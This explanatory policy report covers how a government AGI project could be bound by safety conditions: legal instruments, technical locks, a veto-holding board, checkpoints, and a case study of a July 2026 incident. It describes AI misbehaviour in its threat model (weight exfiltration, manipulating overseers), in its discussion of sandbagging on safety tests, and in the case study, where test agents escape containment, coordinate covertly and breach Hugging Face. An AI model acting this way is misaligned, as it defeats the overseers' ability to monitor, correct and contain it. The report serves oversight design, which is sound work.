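# Safety conditions for a government AGI project

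## What a government AGI project would be, and why people propose conditions for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across essentially all cognitive work. Private companies are trying to build it, and some people expect or want a government to take over. A government AGI project would be a government-directed programme to build AGI, whether the government owns the laboratories or controls them through contracts and law. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, has no such project as of December 2026. But its government has formed closer ties with those companies over the past year, and there is now a small literature on what a full project should look like.

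Much of that literature comes from people worried about AI safety, and their proposals often amount to conditions. A condition is a rule the project must follow to get someone's support or participation. For instance, a researcher might agree to join only if an outside body could halt the work.

### Basic terms

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called model weights, until its output improves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and copying them is physically easy. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) notes that research worth billions of dollars ends up in a file that would fit on a thumb drive. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, and few organizations can afford enough of it to train a leading model.

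Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organization that built it, before any release or without one. Companies use their own models this way for AI research. A secret government project might deploy its models only internally, in which case rules that take effect when a model goes on sale would never apply.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and overseers intend. Nobody knows how hard this will be for systems more capable than people. The AI company Anthropic has said that the difficulty could lie anywhere "from very easy to impossible" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

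The definition of AGI is imprecise. OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If a rule took effect "once AGI exists", people would therefore dispute whether it already applied. It is probably safer to tie rules to things an inspector can observe, such as the start of a training run or a model's score on a test of hacking skill.

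### From reporting duties to a single project

The lightest form of state involvement is requiring companies to share information with the government. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to disclose the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

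*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis in the Cairo Review, describes increasing levels of government control over AI companies. A government can require its approval for certain releases or decide who may use a risky model. It can go further by bringing companies into government work, with classified development, secure facilities, and priority access to chips and electricity. The most extreme option is to seize the companies in a crisis. The intermediate steps are commonly called soft nationalization, in which government control grows but the companies stay in private hands. The analysis holds that this is already under way in the United States, but that a sudden takeover is unlikely, partly because questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law would take too long to settle.

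China's party-state already steers private laboratories through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of compute, so it has less reason to nationalize them. Nationalization might also cause a laboratory to lose its best researchers and fall behind.

Hastings-Woodhouse puts a single centralized project, under the government's direct control, at the extreme end of the range. The government might be able to create one without buying or confiscating anything. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires. Read literally, the act would let a president monopolize the compute needed for the largest training runs, which would shut down rival efforts. People dispute whether that would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

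These safety conditions are meant for a government that builds AGI itself. A government can act as an outside regulator when companies build AI, but when it is the builder, the people who do the work and the people who inspect it answer to the same leader, unless someone has arranged otherwise beforehand.

### How the idea arose

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he forecast that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and that national security officials would step in once they realised it was coming. He expected companies to keep their names and work under government direction, an arrangement closer to defence contracting than to expropriation.

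That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The Commission asked Congress for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and for top priority in defence supply, but neither request concerned safety. Critics of the comparison include Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies misguide AI policy.

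Hastings-Woodhouse's September 2025 report takes a government project as given and proposes ways to make it less dangerous, without taking a position on whether centralization is likely or wise. It draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to recommend seven "safety features", including thresholds beyond which development must halt, a board with binding authority, and protected channels for dissent. The broader priorities behind these features include continually measuring how hard alignment is proving, planning from the start for what happens after AGI arrives, and staying free to abandon a fast build if the evidence shows that nobody can do it safely. The last priority is hard to reconcile with the Commission's recommendation, which makes racing the purpose of the programme.

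### Where the United States stands in late 2026

The main instrument so far is the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model.

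Outsiders cannot tell how voluntary the scheme is in practice while the detailed framework stays secret. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not say whether they would publish it. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, AI policy advocates were still asking Trump to release it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the scheme works as a licensing regime without explicit authority from Congress. The text of the order suggests otherwise. But the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access, and the government temporarily restricted access to one released model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

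Later steps have leaned towards self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to possible future laws. A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal efforts, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The government also runs its own large AI programme, the Genesis Mission. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, but the money is for using AI in 278 research projects, and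 building AGI is not the stated aim.

In early June, Trump voiced interest in public equity stakes in the leading AI companies. The administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake would give the government money and perhaps some votes, which is far less than control over the research.

Draft legislation has also proposed studying nationalization. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and draw up options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 contains the same testing programme and, according to the Cairo Review, the same phrase about nationalization. Her office's summary,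 *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, describes the programme but omits the word "nationalization". Asking a department for options is much weaker than authorizing a takeover, but it means senators have put the possibility in writing before a crisis forced them to.

### The two worries

One worry is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. This could happen well before the system is released. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a model that copies its own weights to outside hardware before training ends, speeds up AI research until humans can no longer monitor it, or manipulates the people overseeing it. The other worry is abuse, in which the system obeys its operators, but they might use it to spy on citizens, crush opponents or hold on to power.

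State control could make loss of control over AI less likely. Companies currently choose their own safety thresholds, which differ. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to run new safety evaluations each time effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) doubled, while Anthropic's was to run them at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at a sixfold one. A single project could set one threshold and stop there without losing its lead to a domestic competitor. How much this helps depends on what officials believe about competitors abroad. If they founded the project to beat China, they have replaced several commercial rivals with one military rival, and they may see a pause as riskier than the companies did.

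Security is another argument for a government project. The RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US military, found that companies may be unable to stop a determined government from stealing model weights unless their own government helps. Yet the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, counts 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached the plant that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear components in American nuclear weapons. The think tank was arguing against a rule that would make companies hand over weights on request, which would create more copies to steal. One well-guarded facility would be a harder target, but the department's record gives little reason to think weights are safe merely because the state holds them.

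The most serious drawback of state control is probably secrecy. A classified project would shut out many of the academics, journalists and independent testers who now find faults in companies' models. Military urgency would make this worse, because an officer who believes the enemy is months behind will be slow to accept a safety delay, and there would be no outside regulator to overrule that officer. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a careless project could do more damage to national security than leaving development with companies.

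Supporters of a government project argue that it would be better protected against abuse, because voters can remove a president and courts can restrain one, while a company's chief executive answers mainly to a board and investors. But a single project would give control of the most capable AI to the government that already controls the army and the police. It would also end companies' ability to refuse government requests, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A single chain of command makes it easier to halt a dangerous training run but also easier to misuse the finished system, so any set of conditions has to address both effects.

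### Support, opposition and conditional acceptance

Supporters of a takeover have quite different reasons for wanting one. The Commission wanted to beat China. Ackerman (2026), writing from the left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the public to seize a dangerous technology from the oligarchs who own it. Adam Thierer opposes a takeover in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues that demands for central management return with every major technology. Senator Bernie Sanders wants neither companies nor governments to build superintelligence and has proposed a permanent ban on it.

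People who accept a project on conditions sit between these camps. Some think centralization could be safer than a commercial race if the government designs it well. Others dislike the idea but expect it to happen anyway, and would like to settle the terms before an emergency does. Their position has an obvious weakness, which is that the government may take the support and drop the terms. The conditions they might ask for are:

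- a safety authority, outside the project's chain of command, that can stop work
- civilian control of the project
- oversight by the legislature
- money and compute that the project can spend only on alignment research
- publication of safety research, even when the rest of the work is classified
- channels through which staff can dissent and report dangers without reprisal
- limits on domestic use, including bans on mass surveillance and political use
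- assurances to rival states that they will not come to harm if they show restraint

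## What makes a condition binding on a government

Suppose some researchers will join a government AGI project only if it follows a rule that training runs above a set size need the safety authority's approval. If they ask the project's director to follow the rule, that is only a request, and the director has no obligation to them. If the director agrees, they have a promise, which the director can break with some damage to his or her reputation if anyone finds out. If the director writes the rule into the project's manual, it becomes a policy, which staff have to follow but the director can rewrite at any time, even on the day of a run.

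A binding condition is a rule that the government cannot easily break or drop once it has the support it wanted. How binding a condition is depends on whether people outside the director's control can find out about an unapproved run and either stop it or impose serious consequences for it.

A state project is hard to bind because the state also writes, interprets and enforces the rules on it. In the United States, the prosecutors and the lawyers who advise the government on the law would answer to the same president as the project's director. But one part of a government can hold another to a rule. Congress can withhold money from a president, and a judge can issue an order against a department. Binding a government to a condition mostly means giving other parts of it power over whoever runs the project.

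### The credible-commitment problem

A promise can fail even when both sides would gain from it, because everyone can see that the person making it will later have a reason to break it. Economists call this the credible-commitment problem. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, explored it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a kidnapper wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises silence, but nothing will enforce that promise after the release. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a crime, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim broke the promise. Being open to punishment helps the victim because it makes the promise believable. Companies benefit in the same way from the "right" to be sued, since few people would lend to a borrower that no court could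 force to repay.

A government recruiting safety researchers needs them before its AGI system works but may need them much less afterwards, especially if the system can do their jobs. Officials may sincerely promise to meet the researchers' conditions and still have strong reasons to break that promise two years later.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, applied the idea to England after 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II suspended repayments to the bankers. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation and could examine spending, the crown could no longer suspend laws by itself, and from 1701 an act of Parliament protected judges from being dismissed by the king at will. North and Weingast argue, using evidence from capital markets, that these institutions let the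 government commit credibly to property rights. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. War created the need to borrow, but lenders also had to be willing. The economic historians Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades, so trust probably grew slowly.

PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, a teaching page on the article, stresses that a rule with the same wording works differently when the ruler can easily change it. This is easy to miss when people negotiate over wording.

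### Three questions to ask of every provision

England's lenders gained people who could see what the crown did with money, people who could refuse it, and laws that the crown could not change alone. The same tests apply to any condition on an AGI project:

- Who would see a breach?
- Who could stop it?
- Who could change the rule, and how fast?

Whether anyone can recognize a breach depends partly on how terms are defined. In its comments on a proposed framework for governing advanced AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the framework does not define "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. It also notes that the US Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. The training-run rule has a similar gap, because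 a project could split one large run into two smaller ones or describe the second half as "fine-tuning". The rule should therefore count all the computation that goes into a model, including what went into any earlier model it builds on.

The table applies the three questions to the training-run rule, assuming that the United States runs the project.

| Instrument | Who would see an unapproved run? | Who could stop it? | Who could change the rule, and how fast? |
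|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Insiders | Nobody outside the project | Whoever made the pledge, at once |
| Executive order | Officials under the president | The president | The president, in a day |
| Statute | Anyone to whom the statute gives access | A court, if somebody has the right to sue | Congress and the president, usually in months |
| Contract | The contractor | Usually nobody; a court may award damages later | Both parties, whenever they agree |
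| Condition on appropriated money | Auditors and congressional committees | Officials who refuse to release the money | Congress, every year |
| Treaty | Other states, if they can inspect | Nobody directly; other states can retaliate | In practice the president, after a notice period |
| Technical lock | The keyholders | Keyholders who withhold consent | Whoever controls the hardware, as fast as engineers can replace it |

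### Pledges: the September 2026 accord

The September accord, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a one-page pledge. It sets no penalties and no timeline, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, so a company subject to the rules was also their main author. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

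The signatories agreed to set up internal controls in addition to the outside audits and board oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump signed too, but the steps are all for the companies to take. Basu reports that Trump compared the document to a constitution, but a constitution is hard to amend, and courts can enforce it against the government.

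In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording on board committees is softer, in that the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

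If the accord contained the training-run rule, an auditor might notice a breach, but nobody could use the accord to stop the run. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force that agreed the dates has no statutory authority and no budget. A company's pledge carries some legal risk because the Federal Trade Commission can sue a business that deceives consumers with a false promise. The commission has no such power over a government department, so the same pledge from a state project would be weaker.

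Pledges can still be useful as drafts of laws. If Congress ever writes the laws hinted at in the accord, it could start from what the companies have already accepted.

### Executive orders

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. An order containing the training-run rule would bind the project's director, who could be fired for ignoring it, but it would do little to bind the president. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his new term, less than 15 months after it was issued, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

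A president may not need to revoke an order publicly. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion under which a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it. On that view, a secret project could start an unapproved run while the published order stayed unchanged. Executive orders also usually contain a clause denying outsiders any right to enforce them in court.

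### Statutes, and why a legislature cannot bind its successors

A statute is harder to remove. Repeal takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without the signature. But no Congress can stop a later one from repealing its laws. The English jurist William Blackstone stated the principle in 1765: "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." Congress could give the safety authority a veto over training runs this year and remove that veto next year in one line of a long defence bill. Many statutes also have emergency exceptions that a president can invoke alone.

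In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court stopped Georgia from cancelling land grants that an earlier legislature had made. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a legislature can repeal old laws, but held that it cannot undo what people have already done under them. Land grants are very different from AI, but the distinction is useful when drafting conditions. Congress could repeal a duty to seek approval for future runs, but a condition that the government carries out at the start, such as publishing safety research, is much harder to reverse.

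Enforcement is a separate weakness, because federal prosecutors answer to the president, who can also pardon offenders. A court would dismiss a private group's case unless the group showed that the unapproved run injured it in some concrete way. A well-drafted statute would therefore let the safety authority go to court with its own lawyers.

### What a government contract can promise

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996). In the 1980s so many American savings banks, known as thrifts, were failing that the federal insurance fund could not afford to close them all. Regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take over failing ones whose debts far exceeded their assets. In return, regulators let the buyers count the gap, called "supervisory goodwill", towards their required capital reserves. In 1989 Congress banned this accounting. Regulators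 then seized and liquidated two of the three thrifts that brought the case, and the third survived by raising private money.

Seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Justice David Souter, who wrote the main opinion, treated the agreements as a kind of insurance. The regulators could not promise that Congress would leave the law alone, but they could promise to cover the loss if it did not. Souter borrowed an example from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow cannot make it rain but takes on the risk that it stays dry. Courts will not read a contract as giving up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax, unless the terms are unmistakable, and a state government cannot sign away some powers at all. Souter left open whether that last limit also applies to the federal government.

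The thrifts asked only for money, not for an exemption from the new law. That limits *Winstar*'s use for AI safety. Suppose a laboratory's contract with the government contains the training-run rule, and officials order an unapproved run anyway. The laboratory could sue, but it might have lost nothing, since the government would be paying for the run. The contract could fix the damages in advance, though courts tend to reject sums that look like a punishment instead of an estimate of loss. Even then, a government that believes AGI will decide its rivalry with China would probably pay almost any sum.

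The parties to a contract can also amend it, and a laboratory that depends on government work may agree to drop a safety condition. Secrecy can also prevent a court from resolving a dispute over the contract. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), which concerned a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from deciding such a claim, neither party can obtain relief.

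Still, the possibility of damages gives officials a reason to hesitate. Souter conceded that it may deter even regulation the country needs, because it makes regulating more costly. The opinion also echoes Schelling's point about the right to be sued. If the government could break its contracts without paying damages, it would lose credibility and have to pay more for every later contract.

### Conditions on money, and treaties

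Congress can also write the rule into the project's budget by barring the use of that money for unapproved runs. Officials who violate this ban break the Antideficiency Act, which carries criminal penalties, although prosecutors appear never to have used them. The people who release funds therefore have a personal reason to ask for proof of approval. The ban usually expires with the budget, so its supporters have to win the vote again each year.

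A dispute in 2011 shows how the executive can resist a condition set by Congress. Congress had barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral dealings with China, but the office hosted Chinese officials anyway, at a cost of about $3,500. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that this broke the law. Justice Department lawyers had already advised that the ban interfered unconstitutionally with the president's control of diplomacy. No court settled the question, but Congress cut the office's budget by about a third for the following year. Congress would find it harder to discipline an AGI project this way if most of its members wanted the project to succeed.

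A treaty involves other states, which have their own reasons to look for breaches. If the training-run rule were in a treaty with inspection rights, a rival's inspectors would probably search harder than a domestic auditor. But US presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Existing AI treaties do not provide the constraint needed here. Stan notes that the European Union ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2026, but the convention excludes national defence.

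### Technical locks

Legal instruments usually require somebody to act after a breach, whereas a technical lock prevents the run from starting until enough keyholders agree. Engineers could design the project's chips not to run any job above the set size without a digital permit, and split the key that signs permits among several people. In a scheme that needs three of five holders, the key is a number hidden in a curve, and each holder gets one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and reveal the key, but two reveal nothing about it. The safety authority, a judge and an officer of Congress might each hold a share, and in an international project rival states could hold some.

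Whoever controls the data centre can eventually get around the lock by replacing the chips, running the job somewhere else or breaking it into pieces too small to trigger the lock. A government can also order its own citizens to hand over their shares of the key. But replacing thousands of chips takes time, and many people would notice. The lock could also block a run that the safety authority wants, if shares are lost or a keyholder refuses to cooperate.

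### States without independent courts

The legal instruments are much weaker in China. Courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the law that lets citizens sue government agencies excludes acts of state in national defence and foreign affairs. A state AGI project would very likely fall under that exclusion. The Cairo Review describes "safe, reliable, controllable" as an official formula that, in military AI, leaves final authority with the state.

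Even China's constitution offers little protection against a determined leadership. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to two terms, but in 2018 the legislature removed the limit by 2,958 votes to 2, about two weeks after the proposal became public. The legislature could repeal a statute giving a safety authority control over training runs at least as quickly. Party inspectors might see an unapproved run and have the power to stop it, but they answer to the leaders who would have ordered it.

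In China, the remaining restraints are mostly practical. If the leadership broke its word to researchers, it might lose some of the people its laboratories depend on. The Cairo Review sees the same risk in nationalization. Foreign governments could inspect and retaliate under an agreement, and Chinese police could not reach keyholders outside the country. Technical locks and foreign inspection therefore matter more in China than the wording of any domestic law.

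The difference from the United States is smaller when an American project is secret, because a judge cannot enforce the training-run rule if nobody with the right to sue knows the run took place.

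## A safety authority with the power to stop work

Requiring the safety authority's approval for large training runs only matters if the authority can refuse and the project then has to stop. This power is a veto. An authority has a veto over a kind of work if the project may not start or continue it without the authority's consent, and nobody who runs the project can overrule a refusal.

Only a veto lets a safety authority keep a dangerous model switched off, though several weaker powers are easily mistaken for one. Suppose the authority concludes that a new model is too dangerous to use for AI research. If the authority can only give advice, the director can still use the model. If the director has a duty to respond, he or she must explain the decision first, but can then go ahead. If the authority has audit powers, it can inspect records and report what it finds, but somebody else decides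 whether to act.

If the project needs the authority's consent, work waits until the authority gives it. If the authority instead has to issue a stop order, work continues until it does, which favours a project that keeps its overseers short of staff or information. Consent is therefore better suited to planned steps, with stop orders kept for unexpected problems.

A government project can have plenty of oversight without giving anyone a veto. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed that companies carry out the riskiest training runs only in secured government data centres. However, the project's own officials would have been the overseers, and the paper explicitly presented the plan as an alternative to pausing. It acknowledged that the research might reveal reasons to shut everything down, but gave no independent body the power to do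 so.

### The Hastings-Woodhouse design

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the most complete design for a veto, in which Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts. The project would need the board's consent for its most dangerous steps, and board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site. Because the board would be part of the project's leadership, its independence would depend heavily on how Congress wrote the statute.

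Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report each time effective compute grew by a set factor and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. The reports would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, internal auditors and a team that estimates risk. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

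Some capabilities, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making and using a biological weapon, would force a halt until the project had effective safeguards. The thresholds for reporting would be lower, so that the board heard about a capability well before it became intolerable. Nobody has a complete list of such thresholds with matching tests. Under this plan, clear evidence that good tests will not be ready in time should itself trigger a pause.

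Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could stop a training run, much as anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. A designated colleague would carry out the instruction and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need more senior approval. The staff might have to justify the halt to the auditors and the risk team within an hour, and a credible concern would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours. The president could also order a halt, but only the board could decide to resume.

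**Checkpoints.** Even if nobody raised an alarm, the project would have to stop and ask for approval:

- before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data
- after pre-training and before post-training, which refines the model's skills and behaviour
- before internal deployment
- before giving the model new permissions, such as access to another computer system

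At each checkpoint the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The burden of proof would be on the team, not the board. Suppose the team wants the model to write code for its successor. The team might argue that the model cannot smuggle out its own weights because it failed a series of hacking tests, its machines have no internet connection, and a second system checks everything it does. The board could then ask whether the model failed the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and whether skilled human attackers had tried to break out of the same machines.

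**Risk estimates.** The risk team would estimate the probability of each catastrophe that the next step could cause, and would forecast several steps ahead. It would have no say in what to do about the risk, because people who want to go ahead may understate it. In 1983 the US National Research Council warned about mixing risk assessment with decisions about how to respond, but it did not recommend separate staff because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI justify a separate team.

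**Automated research.** The board would also approve a plan for using AI to do AI research. The plan would specify what authority AI systems may never have and set a hard limit on how much they may speed up the work. If they made research 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

A limit on research speed is hard to measure, and recent proposals for companies use waiting periods instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legal "speed limits" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the proposed law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. An inspector could check a waiting period from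 two dates if everyone agreed on what counts as helping. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. Companies would also have to disclose some information first, and a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would make them reveal how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

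### Five members, four votes

Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority to pass a checkpoint or to resume training after a pause, and a simple majority for reversible matters such as a new reporting rule. The plan does not specify the board's size or the exact supermajority. If the board had five members and needed four votes to proceed, two members could block a step, whereas blocking would take three under a simple majority. In general, if q of n members must agree, n − q + 1 can block.

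The higher bar prevents some bad approvals at the cost of some good ones. Imagine that each member judges a model correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others:

| | Three votes needed | Four votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a safe model | 94% | 74% |
| Chance of approving a dangerous model | 6% | 0.7% |

If a wrong approval could be irreversible and a wrong refusal would delay the project by some months, this is a good trade. But real members would not judge independently, because they would all read the same safety case. A model that deliberately underperformed on its tests would mislead all five at once, and the voting rule would then add very little protection. Members would need to draw on different evidence, for example by having separate teams test the model.

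Requiring four votes is much safer than requiring four-fifths of sitting members, because seats may be vacant. If the statute requires four votes and one seat is vacant, any remaining member can block. With two vacancies the board cannot approve anything, so a government that neglects to fill seats stops its own project. Under a four-fifths rule, a president could leave three seats empty and proceed with the consent of two allies. A cap of three members from any one party would also leave the governing party's members one vote short of the four needed. Such a cap already applies to the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons plants.

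### Judging safety without judging strategy

The board would decide whether it is technically safe to train a model or to use it for a given kind of research. It would not decide how to use a finished system against a rival, or whether to open talks with China after a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's role in this way because a body that can stop the project already holds a great deal of power. Its members would also be chosen for their knowledge of AI, which gives them no special authority on foreign policy.

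The board will find it hard to ignore competitors when judging safety, because how much risk is acceptable depends on the alternative. Suppose the risk team estimates a 1 per cent chance of losing control of the next model. Officials reply that if the project waits, a rival will build the same thing with a 5 per cent chance of disaster. If they are right, going ahead looks safer. But the board cannot check the 5 per cent estimate, which is an intelligence judgement from people who want approval. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that worries about competitors could affect how much risk board members tolerate, even if they try to ignore those worries.

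Some uses of a model also pose both technical and strategic risks. The board could test whether a forecasting model makes things up, but the model might still cause a crisis if a rival reacted to its forecasts.

Under the existing plan, the board sets the maximum acceptable risk itself, which gives it one of the largest strategic decisions. Congress could partly solve this by writing the limit into the statute before work begins. Elected politicians would then make that decision in public, and the board would decide only whether the evidence met the standard. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate such probabilities, and board members could still adjust their estimates to reach the answer they wanted.

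### Testing the design on the July 2026 breakout

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a research model it never meant to release. Copies of the model, working as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), escaped their isolated test environment. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

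| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | Around this time, one internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual activity | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised server offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing | Security leaders know about the compromise, but do not grasp that agents are cooperating |
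| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detects an intruder, and OpenAI is unaware |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stops the tests after a new alert and links them to the break-in | Both companies |

The calendar trigger would have helped only if the people who had seen the escape thought it worth including in a quarterly report at the end of June. The compute trigger probably would not have required a report, because the model was comparable in scale to one OpenAI already had. The list of capabilities should have required one. Hastings-Woodhouse gives an attempt to break out of the training environment as a reason to stop a run, so a report should have reached the board in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

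That assumes somebody recognized what they were seeing. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The on-call staff in June considered stopping the test and judged it unnecessary, so a right to stop work would not have been enough. A fixed threshold might have worked better, because it would have taken the decision away from them.

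The veto would probably have mattered most on 7 July, when the project restarted the test. Agents were back on the internet the next day. To win the board's approval, the team would have had to explain how agents had taken over a server, and the June finding about the message board might then have reached people who understood it. But the four checkpoints do not clearly cover the restart, because it involved a test rather than training or deploying a model. The design needs another checkpoint before any test run with safeguards switched off.

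OpenAI has since tightened its own rules. Staff should respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like a safety case, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, though all of them work for OpenAI or sit on its board.

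Public disclosure worked as a safeguard when OpenAI's agents caused a security incident at Hugging Face, but it would not have worked for a secret state project. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the agents had belonged to a classified programme, officials could have read the disclosure without revealing that the agents were theirs.

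### Examiners who work on site

A board that meets occasionally depends on what the project chooses to show it. After the July incident, outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI could redact what they wrote. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A board deciding on a restart would either have to wait that long or rely on people who already knew the project well.

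Permanent on-site examiners, like those US regulators already station at the largest banks, would meet that need. The closest detailed proposal for AI is GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026. It recommends that companies host independent evaluators continuously and give them the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. The evaluators would examine how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents may do, and how well aligned its models are. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear route for escalating concerns. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators and says Anthropic has begun working with some.

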